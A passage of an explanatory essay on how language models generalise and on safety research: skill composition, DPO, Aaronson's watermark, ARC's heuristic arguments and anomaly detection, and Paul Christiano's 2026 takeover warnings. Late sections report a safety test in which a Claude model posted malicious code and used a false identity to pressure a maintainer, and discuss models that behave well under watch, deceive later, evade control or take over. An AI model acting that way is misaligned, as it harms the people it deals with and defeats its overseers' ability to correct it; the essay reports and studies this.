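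This argument relies heavily on the scaling law, which already assumes that the model improves on text it has not seen. The theory therefore does not explain how gradient descent achieves this improvement. Sutskever tried to explain this with his compression argument. The guarantee also covers only text like the training data.

The other strong assumption is that texts mix skills at random. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite observation, that a few skill combinations are common in training data and most complex ones are rare. Related skills tend to occur together, so skills are not drawn independently, which conflicts with the assumption. Rarity alone would be compatible with the theory, which allows some skills to be more frequent than others.

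Wei and colleagues grouped skills by how often they occur together and used the groups to choose new combinations that were varied but still sensible. Training on 4,000 examples of these combinations raised the score of one version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, from 34.2 to 36.3 on a test of complex instructions. Training instead on 4,000 examples with randomly paired skills lowered the score to 30.8.

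### Testing combinations of skills

The theorem holds for any set of skills much smaller than the set of texts, so it doesn't depend on the definition of "skill" that the audience had demanded. Running an experiment, however, requires a definition or at least a list of skills.

Arora's argument that models do more than copy depends on the number of possible combinations of skills and topics. With 1,000 skills taken five at a time and 100 topics, there are about 8 × 10¹⁴ combinations. Arora estimated that a large model's training data contains about 10¹³ tokens. Even if a new combination began at every token, the data could cover little more than 1% of them. A model that could only repeat its training data would fail on almost every randomly chosen combination, so regular success is good evidence that it can do more than copy.

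Skill-Mix, the test his group published later in 2023, used 100 topics and 101 skills with Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor. These give only about eight billion combinations of five skills and one topic, so the training data could in principle contain them all. The argument therefore works only if the skills are also rare. If each skill and the topic appear independently in 1% of short passages, a given combination will appear on average once in 10¹² passages. Ten trillion tokens make only about 2 × 10¹¹ passages of 50 tokens, so about four in five combinations would be missing.

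In Skill-Mix, a model writes a few sentences on a given topic using k given skills, and a second model grades the result. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 did reasonably well with five or six skills, while no other model reached a success rate of 15% with three. This fits the prediction that larger models combine more skills, but it can't confirm the rate of doubling because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size.

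Zhao and colleagues then asked whether small models could learn to combine skills from examples. They had GPT-4 write texts that used one, two or three skills and kept the 13,957 that received full marks. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The held-out skills, such as logic and physical knowledge, appeared only in texts with one skill.

After training on these texts, LLaMA-2-13B's success rate at combining three held-out skills rose from 4% to 37%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 8% to 49%. Training only on single skills left LLaMA at 5%, even though it had become much better at each skill. Combining skills therefore seems to be a separate ability, which a small model can partly learn without being made larger. With five held-out skills, LLaMA's success rate was still only 2%. GPT-4 had written the training texts and graded the results, so the group repeated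 the grading with another company's model, Claude 3 Opus, and the findings held.

### Sudden jumps and the order of learning

Some apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo had argued this in April 2023, in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?". Suppose a model's accuracy on each digit of a ten-digit answer rises steadily from 80% to 95%. If only a perfect answer counts and errors are independent, its score rises from 11% to 60%. Choi's multiplication figures used this kind of scoring, so GPT-4's answer of 824,133 counted as completely wrong even though four of its six digits were correct.

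The objection does little to weaken Arora's theory, which does not predict sudden jumps in ability. He and Goyal accepted that most abilities improve gradually as models grow and thought "slow emergence" was a better term. The objection also doesn't solve the practical problem, since someone who needs the exact product can't use an answer that is nearly right.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which abilities appear during training. They gave 91 small tasks to saved versions of models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 chained simple tasks, such as making that change and then putting the result in capitals. A task counted as learned once accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

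Abilities emerged in much the same order in every model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning came late. Combined tasks usually came no earlier than their parts, as one would expect from Arora's theory, but 22 of the 76 cases checked were exceptions.

The choice of metric mattered here too. The orders agreed much less when Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a given share of its own best score. They suspect this is because a weak model's best score can be so poor that it reaches that share without being able to do the task. That is a sensible reason to prefer the fixed threshold, but the evidence for a common order still comes from small models and one way of measuring.

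### Functions in the prompt, and meaning

Gregory Valiant and his colleagues studied in-context learning by training transformers on prompts of the form x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, with a new random linear function f in each prompt. Given examples of a function it had never seen, a trained transformer predicted the next value about as accurately as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data.

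Surya Ganguli and his colleagues varied the number of linear functions used in training. With few functions, the transformer behaved as if no others existed and did badly on new ones. Above a certain number, it behaved as if any linear function were possible and could handle new ones. Ganguli called this "non-Bayesian" because the best strategy for the training data would still have been to consider only the functions used in training. So a transformer can go beyond its training tasks if they are varied enough, though this experiment used linear functions, which are much simpler than language.

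Steven Piantadosi defended the view that language models have a kind of meaning. Critics argue that a system trained only on text can't mean anything by its words because it has no contact with the things they refer to. Piantadosi and Felix Hill had replied in 2022 that much of a concept's meaning lies in its role, or how it relates to other concepts. The concept of a postage stamp, for example, depends on those of letters, payment and a postal service. A network can represent such relations without ever seeing a stamp. On this view, determining whether a model has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, and knowing that it was built to predict words isn't enough. The argument is stronger for abstract words like "justice" than for "red", where the experience of seeing the color seems to be a large part of the meaning.

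*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), from Choi's group, reports experiments with text and images that support the idea that models can produce impressive work without a matching ability to understand it. People usually understand a kind of work before they can produce it at an expert level. The results varied by task, but they are a reason not to judge how much a model understands by how well it writes.

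## Talks on safety: human feedback, watermarks and formal explanations

A model that learns only to predict text picks up people's mistakes along with their knowledge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. Developers want the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. So they usually train the model further, using people's judgements of what it writes.

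In his talk *Towards Reliable Use of Large Language Models*, Christopher Manning, who co-wrote that paper, compared the tools that companies need around a language model to a car's seat belts and warning lights. He presented a tool that makes a model's answers more consistent, another that detects machine-written text, and direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler way to train on people's judgements.

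### Learning from human preferences

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), called its reward, and that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

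How often people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. People choose each answer half the time when the rewards are equal, and they choose an answer whose reward is one point higher 73% of the time.

Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these judgements. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The aim is to maximise

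average reward − β × KL(P, P₀)

where P₀ is the language model before this stage, P is the model in training, and KL measures how far P has moved from P₀. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those that people judged. Without it, the language model could drift towards odd answers that score well and that nobody would like.

This procedure is expensive and often unstable, since developers have to train several networks and keep generating text throughout. Manning and his colleagues found a way around it. The best possible P for this aim has a known formula:

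P(y|x) = P₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is impractical. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[P(y|x) / P₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The language model's own probabilities can then take the place of the reward model. DPO minimises the average of

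−log σ(β log[P(y_w|x) / P₀(y_w|x)] − β log[P(y_l|x) / P₀(y_l|x)])

where y_w is the answer people preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

At the start of training, P equals P₀, so the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the model's implied probability that people prefer the first answer is now 80%, and the loss falls to 0.22. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training.

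In the main experiment, a six-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with human-written ones. GPT-4 chose the model's summary about 61% of the time after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. On news articles, which neither version had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose DPO 58% of the time. They agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with one another, which makes GPT-4's judgments more credible.

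In a smaller test, on writing positive film reviews, DPO did better than reinforcement learning even when reinforcement learning had access to the true reward. This suggests that DPO's advantage came from optimising the same goal better, rather than from a a poor reward model holding reinforcement learning back. However, Rafailov and colleagues tested no model larger than six billion parameters and left open how DPO would work at larger scales.

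DPO caught on quickly. Meta used it to train Llama 3 in 2024, and by 2025 there was enough follow-up work for *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, which describes the method as simpler and more stable. But it did not replace reinforcement learning. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while reinforcement learning lets a model try new answers and get a score for each. This suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. A commenter on Paul Christiano's 2026 post *Returning to ARC* described existing alignment methods as mostly increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and manual adjustment of rewards.

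Both methods share a more basic weakness because they train a model to give answers that people like. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described it in November 2026 as a temporary band-aid. They objected that training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from giving it the goals its developers intended. DPO's mathematics is simpler, but it has the same aim and so doesn't fix this.

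### Aaronson's watermark

Manning's detector, DetectGPT, relies on an unintended pattern in model-written text. A model tends to generate text to which it assigns a higher probability than to close variants, so small changes usually lower that probability. Small changes to human writing are less likely to have this effect. Scott Aaronson's approach was to deliberately add a pattern, called a watermark, to the model's output.

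A computer that generates text normally uses random numbers to pick each token. Aaronson, who explained his scheme to Filan (2023) on a podcast some months before the workshop, replaced them with pseudorandom ones. A function with a secret key takes the last few tokens and a candidate token i, and returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. Without the key, these numbers look random. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, the computer picks the token with the largest value of

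rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

For example, suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and the function returns 0.3 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The values are 0.3^(1/0.75) ≈ 0.20 and 0.8^(1/0.25) ≈ 0.41, so the computer picks the second token, even though the model gave it a lower probability.

Over many choices, each token still comes up as often as the model intended. The value for token i is at most t when rᵢ is at most t^pᵢ, which happens with probability t^pᵢ. The corresponding density is pᵢ t^(pᵢ − 1). Token i wins with the value t if all the other values are below t, and the chance of this is t^(1 − pᵢ), because the probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − pᵢ. So

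P(token i wins) = ∫₀¹ pᵢ t^(pᵢ − 1) × t^(1 − pᵢ) dt = ∫₀¹ pᵢ dt = pᵢ

*Watermarking Notes* therefore classifies the scheme as unbiased, meaning that it doesn't distort the model's probabilities. A small drawback is that the same prompt will produce the same answer every time unless the developer varies something else, because the numbers depend only on the key and the recent tokens.

The winning tokens tend to have high values of r, so someone with the key can detect the watermark without the model or the prompt. They recompute r for each token in a text and add up ln(1/(1 − r)). In unmarked text, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so this score averages 1 per token. In marked text, the average is higher when the next token was less predictable. It is 1.5 for tokens with a probability of 1/2 and about 2.1 for tokens with a probability of 1/4.

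A hundred tokens of unmarked text will therefore score about 100, give or take 10. Watermarked text of the same length will score around 150 if each token had a probability of 1/2. Unmarked text scores that high less than once in 10,000 times. But if the model was certain of a token, that token scores only 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text. Short passages and highly predictable ones, such as standard computer code, are therefore hard to identify as watermarked.

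OpenAI built a working version of the watermark but had not released it by August 2024, when the company said it was concerned that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. *The Wall Street Journal* also reported that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

In October 2024, Google went further and published a related method for models such as Gemini, according to Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025). The method draws several tokens according to the model's probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament, in which keyed pseudorandom scores decide each match. Google tested it on about 20 million Gemini answers and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings.

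Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market were given extra time. China has required labels on AI-generated text since September 2025. Neither law requires a statistical watermark like Aaronson's. People can remove watermarks, so the absence of one does not show that a person wrote the text.

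In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson says that after two years at OpenAI he stayed in the field and used a three-year grant to build a group at the University of Texas that applies theoretical computer science to alignment.

### Looking inside the network

In his talk, Nicholas Carlini showed that deliberately crafted inputs could make safety-trained models misbehave. A model's good behaviour in ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in other situations, which is one reason to study what happens inside it.

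In "Language Models as Statisticians, and as Adapted Organisms", Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley proposed using language models as research assistants, for example to describe in plain English how two large collections of text differ. He also proposed studying a trained network as a biologist studies an organism, by asking how its parts came to be the way they are.

Yonatan Belinkov spoke about localisation, finding the part of a network responsible for a given behaviour. In 2022 he and his colleagues had published a method for locating facts. They disrupted a model's processing of a name such as "the Space Needle" until it no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original activity one piece at a time to see which pieces brought the answer back. Peter Hase and his colleagues found in 2023 that the places this method picks out are hardly better than others for changing the model's factual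 answers, so it is less clear what the method's findings mean.

In *Formalizing Explanations of Neural Network Behaviors*, Christiano (2023) argued that most interpretability research is hard to evaluate because it aims to give people an informal understanding of how a model works. Formal proofs would solve this problem, but they are far out of reach for large networks. He proposed looking for something between the two, and presented this as a research direction without results.

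### Heuristic arguments

His candidate was the heuristic argument, a reasoned estimate that treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

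If someone then shows that the second condition always holds when the first does, the estimate rises to 10⁻¹². A new fact can't overturn a valid proof in this way, so a heuristic argument gives less certainty than a proof, but it is much easier to find. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) posed the main open problem, which is to find a general procedure that accepts sound heuristic arguments and rejects spurious ones.

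The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, hoped to use such explanations to notice when a model behaves normally for an abnormal reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally they show a diamond because light reflects off the same stable arrangement of atoms from one moment to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but this explanation no longer holds. A method that checked the explanation against the system's internal activity could raise an alarm even though the predicted picture looked normal.

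The same check might catch a model that behaves well in training only to stay in use, then gives false answers once nobody is checking. But it isn't clear which differences should count. If a guard stops the robber with new equipment, the diamond also stays in place for an unusual reason. And a model that seeks power all along might behave well in training and later turn on its developers for the same underlying reason, in which case there may be nothing new to detect.

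Researchers outside ARC tested the general idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). They trained language models to behave normally in some situations and oddly in others, then built detectors that looked for unusual internal activity. The detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. The detectors didn't use heuristic arguments, so the results are weak evidence about whether ARC's version would do better.

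A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in a 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it was "mostly on the back burner" at ARC.

### ARC's narrower goal

In 2025 ARC took up the more concrete problem of estimating a network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. If a network with a 20-bit input outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, a statistician would guess that its average output is close to 1. If ARC's structural analysis had suggested 0, its method would raise the estimate only to 100/2²⁰, about 0.0001, because ARC doesn't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. This makes sense if a network might behave well only on the inputs that people test, though it seems perverse for ordinary statistics.

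The first statement of the goal had a loophole. ARC allows the method to read a short explanation of the network, and that explanation could contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring one explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

The clearest success came in 2026 with untrained multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of deep network. The method in Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* works out the approximate distribution of activity in each layer from the one before, without running the network on any input. In theory it needs n times less computing than sampling for the same accuracy, where n is the number of units in each layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often ran slower because the code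 was not optimised. It could also estimate some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30%. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems, including a version of 3-SAT, a standard logic problem.

None of this yet works for trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety. The method starts from simple bell-curve approximations and tracks the most important departures from them. Training can make other, more specific departures important, and the method would need advice about which ones to follow. Another possible obstacle is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them would be hopeless,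 so ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training. According to the 2026 overview, ARC's researchers do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning such structure into advice.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In his post he distinguished two bets. He thinks the first, that every surprising behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, is very likely to be right, and *Explaining computational phenomena* (Christiano, 2026) presented a formal version of it. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks this may well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

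He chose this project over many others despite those poor odds because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI is broadly superhuman, and few people are preparing an alternative.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano's public statements became more urgent that autumn, around the time the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and its safety committee. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By his definition, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, a takeover means that AI systems that pursue goals decide what happens on Earth, and people who want to stop them are as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

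One of Christiano's examples, as Field reported, was a safety test in which a Claude model posted malicious code to a public software project. When a maintainer stood in its way, the model created a false identity to pressure that person. Christiano considers such behaviour a natural result of training that rewards success at a task. His post argues that penalising bad behaviour may only teach a model to avoid getting caught, and that a more capable model could do this by preventing people from regaining control.

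In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, published on 16 November, he spoke as a private citizen and put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers continue at full speed without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. These estimates are one expert's judgements rather than the output of a model others could check. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he based them partly on recent progress, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month.

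Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks will take at least months. Otherwise, he argues, a company that slowed down for safety could lose its methods to a rival that did not. He admits this view is not widely held.
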